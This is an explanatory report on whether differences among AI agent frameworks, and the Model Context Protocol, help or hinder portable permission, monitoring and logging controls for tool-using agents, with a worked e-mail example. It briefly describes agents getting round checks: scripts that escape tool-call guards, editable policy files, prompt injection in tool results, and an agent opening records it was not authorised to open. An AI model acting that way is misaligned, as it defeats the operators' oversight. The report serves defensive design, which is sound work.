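# Whether fragmented agent frameworks block portable safety controls for tool-using AI

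## How an agent's tool call works and where controls attach

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it can call tools and act on the results. The tools are ordinary software that can search files, query databases, run commands or send e-mail. The agent framework is the software around the model that runs the loop, offers the tools and carries out the calls. Some frameworks are libraries that developers use to build their own agents. Others, usually called harnesses, are finished programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both for programming.

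An agent can send a message as well as draft one, so the people responsible for it want to limit what it may do, monitor its actions and keep a record. Ideally they would write those safeguards once and use them everywhere, but frameworks differ in how they describe tools, where they let outside code intervene and what they record. Do these differences prevent one set of permissions, monitoring and logging from working across products? If the industry converges on shared standards, chiefly the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects agents to tools, would oversight get easier, or would a single flaw expose more systems?

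### One e-mail from request to result

Suppose an employee asks an agent to e-mail a meeting summary to a colleague, Alice. The employer's only rule about e-mail is that none may go to outside recipients.

The framework begins by sending the model the employee's request and a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. For a tool named `send_email`, these might be a recipient, a subject and a body. The framework can already apply a control here by leaving `send_email` off the list, though that would also stop the message to Alice. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), distinguishes availability, which determines which tools an agent can invoke, from authorization, which determines what it may do with them.

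The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names `send_email` and fills in the arguments. This request does not itself send the email. As Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* puts it, "the model never runs anything on its own". Developers can train a model to decline some requests, or to rank its operator's instructions above text it finds in a document, but training only makes this behavior more likely and does not guarantee it. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, therefore emphasizes limits outside the model's reasoning, which no text in its context can override.

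Most of the options for control are at the next stop, the framework. It can check the recipient against a policy (a machine-readable rule), show the message to the employee and wait for approval, pass it to a monitor (a program or second model that judges whether an action is safe), log it, or drop it. If the framework has a hook, a point where outside code can inspect, change or stop a step, people other than its maker can add such checks. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built a safety audit for harnesses called HarnessAudit, say the decisive choices are made at this stage, where the harness rather than the model determines which actions are available, who may invoke them and when the run ends.

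A call that passes goes on to the tool, which may be a function inside the same program or a separate program called a tool server. The framework reaches a tool server through a protocol client, which puts the call into an agreed message format and can also hold it back or log it. An organisation can put a gateway on this route, a shared service that handles the traffic of many agents. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines), places a gateway in front of every tool server. The gateway sends each call's agent, user, tool and arguments to a separate policy engine, and logs the call with the decision. The tool server can run its own checks before it hands the message to the mail service, which will at least verify the sender's credential.

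The operating system sits beneath all of this, starting programs and opening files and network connections. It matters because a tool can do more than its name suggests. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script and later runs it. The script saves changes to a code repository, but a check on tool calls detects only a request to run a script. A script could also send e-mail. The operating system can block the connection, but it works with processes, files and network addresses, so it can't distinguish an e-mail to Alice from one to a stranger.

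Finally, the tool returns a result, such as a confirmation or an error, and the framework adds it to the conversation. A tool that reads an inbox returns text written by strangers. Some of that text may be prompt injection, which is written to make the agent follow the writer's instructions instead of the user's, so results need monitoring too. The ordered record of model calls, tool calls and results is called the trace.

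Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, compare six enforcement points, places where a policy decision applies before an action takes effect. For the e-mail rule their comparison comes out roughly like this:

| Enforcement point | Information available there | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guard next to the model | Tool name and arguments | Misses calls that take another path, for instance from a sub-agent |
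| Guard in the framework's loop | The task, earlier steps, sub-agents' calls | Works within one framework |
| Wrapper around the tool | Tool and recipient | No record of what prompted the message; blind to side effects |
| Gateway or tool server | Recipient, operation, access token | May lack the user's task |
| Operating system | Programs, files, connections | Cannot tell a permitted e-mail from a forbidden one |
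| Mail service | The message and the sending account | Often no information on who asked the agent to send it |

A check close to the model has the most information about the task but is the least certain to stop the action, and the reverse is true close to the mail service. Surapani and colleagues conclude that organisations should layer several enforcement points, and they add that no standard fixes where a control must sit in every framework. Their design argument uses a constructed example and no measurements. The mail service can apply this particular rule whatever framework the agent runs in, because the rule needs only the recipient's address, which the service has. Enforcement is harder when the agent uses the employee's own account, because the service then cannot restrict the agent without restricting the employee.

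### Function calling, MCP and the many frameworks

In function calling, an application passes its tool definitions directly to a model provider's interface and runs the calls itself. OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out five steps: the application sends the request with the tools, receives a tool call, executes its own code, sends back the output, and receives either an answer or more calls. An identifier links each output to its call. Anthropic's version has the same structure but uses a `tool_use` block for the call and a `tool_result` block for the result, where OpenAI uses `function_call` and `function_call_output`, so a logging program written for one needs a translation for the other. Some tools, including web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers instead, and the application usually learns of these calls only after they have happened, too late for a hook in the application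 to stop them.

MCP covers communication between the framework and the tool. The AI application is the host, and it creates one client for each server it connects to. In the message formats set out in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client sends a `tools/list` request and the server replies with names, descriptions and schemas. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry for the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the name and arguments, and the server returns the result. A company can write one mail server and connect it to any host that supports the protocol. The model still makes function calls in its provider's format, and the host turns them into MCP messages. MCP does not standardize the agent's loop. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the protocol does not dictate how applications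 use models or manage context, and the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) leaves security policy and consent to the host.

Developers have built many frameworks above that layer, with more than one hundred on open-source platforms by October 2025, according to *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025). *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes AutoGPT, a 2023 program that set its own sub-goals and called tools, as a catalyst for this growth because its demonstration spread widely. The open-source libraries do different jobs. LlamaIndex connects models to data, LangChain chains prompts, tools and memory, and CrewAI coordinates agents with different roles. The large cloud companies also added their own frameworks.

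Much of this variety is sensible, because the systems suit different tasks. LangGraph lays work out as an explicit graph of steps, which suits a business process with fixed branches. SWE-agent, one of the systems in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), has an interface made for code repositories. But the variety also means that parts do not transfer easily. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (2025), a proposal for a common way to describe agents, attributes this to differences in configuration, in what components mean and in assumptions about execution. The proposal is about reusing agents, but a safety control attached to those same components is hard to transfer for the same reasons.

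### Permissions, monitoring and logging

Three kinds of control have come up in the e-mail example, and they need different things from a framework.

Zhou and Zhang use "permission" only for a unit of policy that allows one specific operation. They distinguish it from a grant, by which a user delegates part of their authority for a task, and from an approval, by which a person explicitly confirms a sensitive step. A permission check has to run before the message is sent, examine the recipient the tool will actually use, and be able to stop the call. It should also be quick, because agents can make hundreds of calls in a session. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a check that considers the task and its history may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds per call.

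Monitoring means assessing an agent's behaviour, which often requires looking at more than a single call. An agent may have good reason to read a confidential file and good reason to send an e-mail, but sending the e-mail right after reading the file may be a leak. A monitor therefore needs all or much of the trace. It can check a pending action or a finished run, and it can raise an alarm without blocking anything. It will sometimes be wrong, so its operators also need to know how often it misses real problems and how often it flags harmless behaviour.

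Logging requires no judgement or power to intervene, but a log has to be complete, in order, and independent of the agent's own account. Liu and colleagues collected their evidence through channels the agents could not manipulate, because an agent can reach a correct answer after opening records it was not authorised to open. For the e-mail, a useful log would show who made the request, what the model proposed, which rule applied and what the mail server did. Those facts come from separate components, so somebody has to join them afterwards. A common identifier makes that possible, and the Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) sets the names of the fields that carry one.

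### Three levels of portability

A portable control is a permission, monitor or log requirement that can move between frameworks. Controls can be portable to different degrees, and the e-mail rule can meet one level of portability but fail the next.

At the lowest level, the written rule can move between frameworks. An administrator writes "deny `send_email` if the recipient's domain is not ours" in some policy language, and a second framework loads the same file. The rule may still need some adaptation, because the second framework might use another name for the tool or keep copied recipients in a separate field. Someone also has to define "outside", for example by deciding whether it includes a contractor with a company address. Zheng and colleagues measured how heavily rules depend on such context in the instruction files of 64 popular code repositories. Of 1,127 rules that software could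 in principle check, only 26.4% contained everything a checker would need. The others depended on facts about the project or the task at hand. Office rules may be more or less self-contained than rules for programming projects, but the e-mail rule clearly depends on context too.

Enforcement is the second level. Here the new framework applies the rule at the same moments and with the same information. Zhou and Zhang describe how this can fail while the text stays intact. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records both the content and the recipient correctly. When the system issues a credential for the mail service, however, it reduces all that to a general permission to send mail. The service validates the credential, correctly, and would let a message to Bob through. They express the requirement as a condition:

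α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E(M(P)) is every effect those controls leave possible. The function α translates these effects into the policy's vocabulary, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows. The rule has failed if the controls leave any other effect possible, such as delivery to Bob. If they block effects the policy allows, the agent can't do some legitimate work. Two frameworks implement P differently, so the condition must hold for each separately.

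This level also covers when a control runs. *Sapien* (2026) presents a policy engine for use with any framework, but the harness must still call it when a request arrives, before each tool call and after each result. The plain e-mail rule needs only the check before each tool call. A stricter version, "no outside e-mail once the agent has read a confidential file", also needs the results, so a framework that never passes them on cannot enforce it.

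The third level is effect, meaning that the control prevents the same harm under test. The e-mail rule is meant to keep company information from reaching strangers, and e-mail is one route among several. Suppose two frameworks check every `send_email` call identically, but one of them also gives the agent a file-sharing tool. The rule holds in both frameworks but protects less in the one with file sharing. What the agent does after a refusal can also differ. *Sapien* places the active policy in the agent's context, which may help the agent return to the user's task, whereas Zheng and colleagues describe bare operating-system errors as confusing to agents. To establish portability at this level, researchers have to run the same tasks and attacks in both frameworks and compare the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that reach their goal. They also have to count the legitimate messages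 that still arrive, because a framework that sends no e-mail would get a perfect score on the attacks.

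## The arguments for and against a common standard

The first argument for a common standard is that it reduces the number of connections a company has to build. Suppose a company uses eight frameworks and wants the same five controls in each: a permission check, an approval screen, a log collector and two monitors. If every control attaches to every framework in its own way, the company has to build 40 connections. With a common interface, each framework and each control needs only one connection, for a total of 13. In general, F frameworks and C controls need F×C connections without a common interface and F+C with one.

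The interface continues to save work after installation because frameworks change. If each of the eight frameworks has four releases a year, someone has to recheck 160 connections annually without the interface and 32 with it. The market research firm Forrester says in its post *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) that enterprises will "hand-build the propagation logic for every integration" until agents carry a portable description of their identity. Microsoft makes a similar case for a portable policy file.

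A company with one framework and five controls saves nothing with a common interface, because it needs five direct connections but six through the interface. The gains go mainly to large organisations with many frameworks and to firms that sell monitors, while the makers of frameworks do much of the work. If two of the eight frameworks do not support the interface, the total number of connections rises from 13 to 21. If the interface leaves out tool results, the stricter e-mail rule, which depends on what the agent has already read, still needs its own connection to every framework.

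This argument also shows only that fragmentation makes portable controls harder to build. Forty connections are tedious, but a large company can build them. To show that fragmentation prevents portable controls, one would have to find frameworks with no adequate place to attach them.

### Conditions for a control that an agent cannot avoid

Controls that are easy to connect are of little use if the agent can bypass them. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, set out the classic conditions for a reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and the files, devices or other objects they try to use. The monitor must check every attempt, resist tampering, and be small and simple enough for people to verify. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* separates this mechanism from the specification it enforces, much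 as the first two levels of portability separate enforcement from text.

Checking every attempt, a principle known as complete mediation, is difficult for a portable control. A framework would have to call the control for function calls, MCP calls, calls by sub-agents and calls that run on the model provider's own servers, which a hook in the application usually cannot stop. Since the 1970s the principle has also covered start-up, recovery and maintenance, and has required caution about reusing earlier decisions. An agent framework may, for example, resume a crashed session with its old permissions, or honour last week's "always allow" click after an administrator has changed the rule. A useful standard would therefore have to specify when frameworks must call the control, including in cases like these, as well as the format of the call.

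Making a policy portable can conflict with protecting it from tampering. A policy is easiest to move as a text file in the project's folder, but a coding agent can often edit files there. The administrator needs to keep the policy, the log and the code that runs the check where the agent cannot change them. A common file format does not provide this protection, which depends on how each installation restricts the agent's access to files.

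The third condition, small size, partly favours a common component, because one compact policy engine is easier to inspect than eight. But each framework needs an adapter to translate its calls for the engine, and someone has to verify the adapters too, because even a perfect engine will fail if an adapter reads the recipient from the wrong field. A monitor that is itself a language model cannot meet the condition, since nobody can establish by inspection what it will do with every input. It may still catch things that fixed rules miss, so it can supplement a reference monitor but not replace one.

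All this favours a single mechanism that experts have examined closely. But another old security principle, least common mechanism, is to minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on, because a mistake there can harm everyone.

### The monoculture argument and its critics

In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and five other security specialists made a well-known case against uniform software. They were writing about Microsoft Windows, which by an estimate they cite made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because nearly all the computers they reached had the same flaws. Spare copies protect an organisation against random faults, such as a failed disk, but not against an attack that works on every copy. For that it needs different kinds of system, so that one attack does not disable them all.

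The report was published by a trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, although the association said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. The authors criticized one company's product and did not object to open standards. They blamed customer lock-in on the lack of published, stable interfaces, and according to a summary by EDRi, a European digital rights group, they recommended publishing certain specifications. An open protocol with several independent implementations is closer to what they wanted than to the product they criticized.

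Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, thought the monoculture argument too simple. In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to put virtually identical software on its new desktop computers, and 18 speakers from industry and academia met to discuss the security risks. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports their findings, which differ by type of attack:

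- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone set a system up. Uniformity helps here, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully and lock it down.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software's design or code. Uniformity makes these worse, since one attack works everywhere.
- Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and exploit the trust that others place in it. Here diversity does the damage. Different machines have different weaknesses, so the attacker has more ways in and needs only one.

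The workshop report recommended going ahead with the uniform desktops while adding automated diversity. This technique randomly changes details of each copy of a program, such as its memory layout, to disrupt attacks that rely on those details without changing what the program does. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, call the combination "a very sensible defense".

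The diagnosis applies to agents better than the remedy does. An e-mail tool with no limit on recipients is a configuration error, and a standard profile written by experts would help prevent it. Agents that share credentials, or accept each other's output as instructions, are exposed to trust attacks. But the workshop report notes that automated diversity did not handle interpreted languages, and many agent frameworks are written in one, Python. It also could not protect against flaws in what an interface means, because every correct implementation shares that meaning. Prompt injection is a similar problem because it works through the text a model reads, which rearranging a program's memory does not change. The case for uniformity was also uncertain, because participants believed that configuration errors were the main source of vulnerability but had no data to confirm it.

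Other critics doubted that anyone could obtain enough diversity to matter. Bradner (2004) calculated that a given flaw would put only about 10% of an organisation's machines at risk if it used operating systems from ten vendors who shared no code, but could not imagine finding more than three such vendors. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, argued in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) that two systems are little better than one, and that one system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert administrators.

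Agent frameworks are not scarce in this way, but expertise is more likely to be, because a company with four frameworks needs people who can secure all four. Some of the variety may also be superficial. Two frameworks with different names and interfaces can contain the same MCP software development kit or call the same model, in which case a flaw in the shared part affects both.

### Ten deployments, with separate flaws or a shared one

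Sharing a component across agent deployments can reduce the chance that any of them is flawed but increase the chance that all of them are. Suppose an organisation has ten deployments, each with a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If they run unrelated software and the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one flawed deployment is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the chance that all ten are flawed is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. If the flaw would be in a component that all ten share, both chances are 10%.

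| | Independent flaws | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least one deployment flawed | 65% | 10% |
| Five or more flawed | About 1 in 600 | 10% |
| All ten flawed | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Expected number of flawed deployments | 1 | 1 |
| Expected number of separate flaws to repair | 1 | 0.1 |

The expected number of flawed deployments is one either way. With a shared component, failures are rarer but affect every deployment at once. Whether that is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of flawed deployments. If ten flawed deployments do exactly ten times the harm of one, the organisation has no reason to prefer either arrangement. But ten simultaneous failures may do more harm than that, since staff cannot move work to a system that is still safe. If harm grows with the square of the number affected, the expected harm is equal only when the shared component's chance of a flaw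 is 1.9%, which means it must be about a fifth as likely to have a flaw as each separate component.

In 2005, Geer's *monoculture on the back of the envelope* applied the same kind of formula to a company with y computers, each with a probability x of infection. The chance of at least one infection is 1 − (1 − x)^y. Geer assumed that any infection would spread through the company, so with 5,000 computers, an individual risk of 1 in 7,200 gives an even chance of losing them all.

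That assumption can reverse the comparison for the ten deployments. Suppose they run different software but share a powerful credential, so that an attacker who gets into one can take over the rest, as in the trust attack. The 65% is then the chance that all ten are exposed, compared with 10% with the shared component. Using different software limits the damage only if the organisation also isolates its deployments from one another.

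A shared component is easier to repair. One team can fix a flaw for everyone, whereas an organisation with ten unrelated products has to follow ten suppliers, and news of a flaw in one product reveals little about the others. Suppose that there are ten deployments, that each component has a 10% chance of a flaw, and that a fix reaches every deployment in three days for the shared component but thirty for separate products. The expected exposure is then 3 deployment-days (10% × 10 × 3) with the shared component and 30 (10 × 10% × 30) with the separate ones. Identical copies can also help to find flaws. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that independent copies of a program monitor for faults and attacks together, and that a copy that detects a problem warn the rest.

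The result of that sum depends heavily on the assumed speeds. An organisation that never installs the patch gains nothing from it, and the patch may show attackers where the remaining copies are weak. The sum also assumes equal 10% chances. More people may examine a popular component, which would lower the risk, but attackers also have more to gain from attacking it. Reported flaws in components that many agents share give some evidence on this.

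### Sharing a specification, a software kit or a service

People use "convergence" for several arrangements that concentrate risk differently. Products can follow one specification while each company writes its own code. They can share one implementation, such as a software development kit for MCP. They can also send their traffic through one service, such as a gateway, or look up tools in one registry.

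| What products share | What a flaw can affect | What a repair requires |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Every product that follows the flawed rule; coding errors stay separate | A revised text, then changes by each maker |
| Software kit | Every product that uses the affected version and feature | One patch, then an update of each installation |
| Gateway or registry | Every agent that depends on the service | One repair by the operator |

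A common specification leaves most coding errors independent. Suppose each of ten deployments has a 10% risk of a flaw, made up of a 2% chance of a flaw in the specification they all share and a separate risk of about 8.2% in its own code. The chance of at least one flawed deployment is then 58%, and the chance that all ten are flawed is 2%. Both figures fall between those for fully independent and fully shared flaws. The 2% is hard to reduce, however, because better programming does not correct a flawed specification. Schneider's workshop report states that "standards are a form of monoculture" and warns that a successful standard gives attackers a reason to look for weaknesses in it. The report still advised the Air Force to adopt standards cautiously and to work on the vulnerabilities they would create.

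Makers who use a common software kit also share its coding errors, though an attacker still has to reach each installation separately. A central service removes that obstacle. Schneider makes this point about a virtual machine manager, the software that lets several servers run on one computer. An attacker who compromises it controls every server it hosts, which makes it an attractive target. A gateway that holds credentials for many agents is a similarly attractive target.

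The gateway is also the most convenient place for a control, because the operator can change a rule or fix a flaw for all agents at once and keep the records together. But the operator needs to plan for failures. If the gateway fails and blocks all calls, every agent behind it loses its tools, and if calls can bypass it during a failure, the control no longer applies to them. The number of people affected depends on who runs the gateway. A company's own gateway puts that company's agents at risk, while a public registry can spread a bad entry across many companies.

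So an organisation can accept one kind of convergence without the others. For example, several independently written gateways could apply the same policy format. That would save much of the integration work without sending every company's traffic through one program, although a mistake in the format would still affect every gateway.

### What industry and government bodies recommend

In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum divides controls among the model, the surrounding system, the harness and the tools, rather than treating a common protocol as a security solution in itself. It assigns responsibilities to developers, deployers, tool providers and users according to the layers they control. Because an agent's actions pass through the harness, the Forum calls it a natural point for monitoring, logging and enforcement. It says that fixed limits on files and network connections are well suited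 to the execution environment, and that classifiers that detect attacks complement these limits.

According to the brief, the security of access controls in protocols such as MCP depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees alone". A rule's text can therefore be portable even when its enforcement is not. One of the brief's examples shows why several layers have to work together. An agent is especially dangerous if it can read private data, encounter untrusted content and communicate externally, and one proposed rule is never to allow all three together. Anyone can copy that rule between frameworks, but to apply it the deployer needs to know what every connected tool can do, which a list of tool names may not show.

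Forrester disputes that one agent protocol should win out over the others, attributing their variety to "genuinely different design scopes rather than competing attempts at the same problem". For example, MCP connects agents to tools, while Google's Agent2Agent protocol coordinates agents with one another. If that is right, merging the existing protocols would not produce a common control layer, because none of them was designed as one. Forrester identifies three missing pieces: complete and stable standards for recording what agents do, a portable description of an agent's identity and permissions, and common formats for passing policy changes between the systems that build, run and govern agents.

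The firm expects independent control products to arrive anyway. In a February 2026 poll of 47 technology vendors, 79% called them a distinct product category, and 40% reported customers actively asking for one. Because vendors have an interest in saying so, the poll is better evidence of what companies plan to sell than of what would make agents safer.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants common standards, but its initial reasons concern trust and adoption more than the oversight of individual agents. In February 2026, NIST warned of "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes voluntary guidelines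 and the removal of barriers between protocols, so it does not ask companies to adopt one framework or require a particular control.

NIST's work on identity is more specific. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) opened a consultation on the subject. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's August blog post, *Back to the Future*, draws on those responses and advises organisations to build on the identity standards they already have. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it, and short-lived credentials that permit only narrow actions. In the e-mail example, the mail service could then apply different rules to the agent and the employee, whatever framework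 the agent ran in.

The post also points to AuthZEN, a specification for a standard interface to policy engines outside the application. This comes close to the common interface in the F×C argument, at least for permission checks. AuthZEN would not make a framework send every call to the policy engine, so the framework, or a gateway or operating system beneath it, would still have to ensure complete mediation. The post cautions against relying on people for this, because users who receive too many approval requests get into the habit of clicking "allow".

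NIST has not yet turned this advice into a finished design that companies could test their products against. Its NCCoE project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments on the project's scope and feasibility, and on whether a practical demonstration is the best way to proceed.

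## What the MCP specification settles about permissions and logging

NIST is still deciding what to demonstrate, but MCP already has a published specification that companies can build to. It uses the graded wording of internet standards. A product must meet every "must" to conform, but it can depart from a "should" for good reason, and developers can choose whether to implement a "may". Much of what an administrator would want for oversight is only a "should" or a "may".

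The release of 28 July 2026 was the fifth, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

| Release | Changes that bear on permissions and logging |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | First version, with local connections and an early form of HTTP connection |
| March 2025 | A chapter on authorization; a new HTTP transport |
| June 2025 | Further work on authorization, with each token tied to one server |
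| November 2025 | Client metadata documents; consent to extra permissions as the need arises |
| July 2026 | No sessions, required headers, issuer checks, fixed names for trace fields, deprecation of Logging |

No newer release had appeared by early December 2026. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, which the maintainers updated on 16 November, moves the target for the next release from December to 30 March 2027.

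### How a client gets access to a server

Authorization is optional in MCP. The rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) cover only HTTP connections, which clients use to reach a server over a network. A local server is a program that the host starts on the same computer and communicates with through standard input and output (stdio). Under the specification, such a server should not follow the authorization rules and should instead take its credentials from its environment, such as a setting that holds a key to the employee's mailbox. The agent can then do whatever that key permits, and MCP adds no further limit. The June 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) made the same distinction between HTTP and stdio.

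HTTP servers that do use authorization follow OAuth, the web standard that lets one application use a person's account at another. For a mail server the steps are roughly these:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The mail server refuses it and returns the address of a file that names its authorization server, the service that issues tokens.
2. The client looks up that service and identifies itself.
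3. The client opens a browser, where the employee signs in and approves the access.
4. The client receives a code and exchanges it for an access token.
5. The client attaches the token to every later request, and the mail server checks it each time.

Later revisions tightened individual steps. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* notes that tokens have had to be audience-bound since mid-2025, so each token works at only one server. The client must name the server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other. Without this check, a calendar server that received an employee's token might be able to use it at the mail server. The check does not restrict what the agent does at the server the token is meant for.

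The November 2025 revision changed how clients identify themselves. Under an older method, Dynamic Client Registration, a client registered itself automatically with each authorization server. The Model Context Protocol change list for November recommends client metadata documents instead. The application's maker publishes a small file with the application's name and the addresses to which approval codes may be sent, and the file's web address serves as the application's identifier. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* text for that revision, the authorization server fetches the file, checks that the identifier inside matches the address, and shows the name on the approval page. The server can also accept only applications from domains the company trusts. The file identifies an application, such as a particular coding tool, but not an individual agent or its task. The July 2026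 revision deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, and the Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) allows its removal from 28 July 2027.

The specification added issuer validation in July 2026. One MCP client may deal with many authorization servers, so it could be tricked into sending one server's approval code to another. The client now records which authorization server it expects before it opens the browser, and must reject a reply that names a different one. But the specification only recommends that authorization servers include their name in the reply. If a server neither includes it nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect to make including the name a requirement.

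Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, observes that these refinements apply established OAuth practice and introduce no fundamentally new concepts. This helps companies, whose identity teams already run OAuth systems.

### Central control through the company login

In the standard flow, each employee decides in the browser whether to authorize a server. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension that became stable in June 2026, moves that decision to the employer's identity provider, the service that handles company logins. The maintainers' announcement, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), explains that security teams have no consistent policy or central audit trail when every employee authorizes every server individually.

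The employee signs in once. To reach the mail server, the client requests a signed grant from the identity provider, which checks the company's policy. That policy can depend on the employee's group, role and other conditions. If it allows access, the client exchanges the grant for an access token at the mail server's authorization server; otherwise, the client receives no token. An administrator can therefore limit the mail server to the sales department in every client that supports the extension. At launch, these clients included Claude and Visual Studio Code. Okta was the first identity provider, and the supported servers included those from Asana, Atlassian and Figma.

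The identity provider's audit trail can cover only employee sign-ins and the client's requests for grants, because the client sends tool calls directly to the server. The trail can show that an employee's client obtained access to the mail server, but it does not list the messages that the agent then sent.

According to the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* extension, withdrawing an employee's access takes effect immediately across all clients. In practice, the delay depends on the servers, and even a one-minute delay gives an agent time to make many calls. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) points out that a server may store the result of a token check to save time, and that if it stores the result for 60 seconds, it will accept a revoked token for up to 60 seconds.

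### What a token can express about the e-mail rule

An access token limits an agent through scopes, which are short labels for kinds of access, such as `files:read` and `files:write` in the specification's examples. MCP defines how a client asks for scopes but has no common list of them, so one mail server might use `mail:send` and another a different label for the same thing. A policy that mentions scopes therefore needs a translation for each server.

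A token with the scope `mail:send` would let the agent email any stranger as well as Alice, which is the loss of detail that Zhou and Zhang warned about. The maker of the mail server could prevent this by offering separate scopes for internal and external mail. The specification allows this, because a server may use a request's arguments to determine which scopes it needs. The employer's authorization server would then issue only the internal scope, and that mail server would enforce the rule whatever framework the agent ran in. This would work only if the maker had thought of the distinction and someone had told the server which domains belong to the employer.

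A refused request can also lead to wider access. When a token lacks a scope, the server should name the missing scope, and a client acting for a user should then request a new token that covers both that scope and the ones it requested earlier. If the employer leaves this choice to employees and one of them approves a single message to an outside supplier, the new token covers external mail in general for as long as it remains valid. An employer that wants a separate approval for every outside message has to build that check into the framework or the mail server.

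A token can't express the stricter rule, because the rule depends on what the agent has already read and a token records only access granted in advance. The file server and the mail server may also use different authorization servers, and neither receives the other's calls. Only a component that handles calls to both, such as the framework or a gateway, can apply the rule.

MCP also lacks a standard identity for the agent itself. The Model Context Protocol roadmap acknowledges that authorization assumes "a person with a browser at consent time", although the caller is increasingly an agent acting for someone who is absent, or a sub-agent that should have less authority than its parent. The maintainers plan to work on both cases. For now, NIST's advice to give each agent its own identity goes beyond the protocol.

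### Requests without a session

Until July 2026, a client began by exchanging an `initialize` message with the server. An HTTP server could assign a session ID, which the client had to repeat in every later request. A company that ran several copies of a server had to route each client back to the same copy or share session records among the copies. The July revision removes the opening exchange and the session. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and any copy of the server can answer it.

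The meeting summary for Alice would now travel in a request like this, with some details left out:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer ...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: send_email

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "send_email",
   "arguments": {"recipient": "alice@ourcompany.example",
                 "subject": "Meeting summary",
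                 "body": "..."},
   "_meta": {...}}}
```

The lines above the blank line are headers, and the part in braces is the body. The `_meta` field holds information about the request, including the client's name and version. The client supplies these details itself, so they help with debugging but do not prove which program made the call.

To keep state between calls, a server now creates a handle, such as the number of a draft message, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. If the server needs an answer from the user, it returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. A mail server could use this to ask for confirmation before sending anything outside the company, and the same question would work in every host that supports the feature. But the server cannot verify that the answer it gets from the client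 came from a person. The roadmap lists proof of human presence only as a topic under discussion.

Removing sessions from MCP changes little for the stricter e-mail rule. A session linked one client to one server, so a session with the mail server never included what the agent had read from the file server.

### What a gateway can read in the headers

Tool calls over HTTP must now include the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers, which repeat information from the request body so that a gateway can find it easily. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly".

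Körbächer gives an example of a rule that security teams used to request without success: no more than ten `execute_sql` calls per customer per minute, and none in a certain region from test machines. Enforcing it meant searching the body of every request, so in most cases nobody wrote the rule. With the new headers, the gateway can enforce it with a simple comparison. The gateway must still decrypt the connection, because HTTPS encrypts headers as well as bodies, but it no longer has to interpret each body.

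The standard headers don't contain enough information to enforce the e-mail rule. They show that the agent is calling `send_email`, but the recipient, subject and text are in the arguments. A gateway that reads only these headers can block all e-mail or limit its rate, but it cannot allow the message to Alice while blocking one to a stranger.

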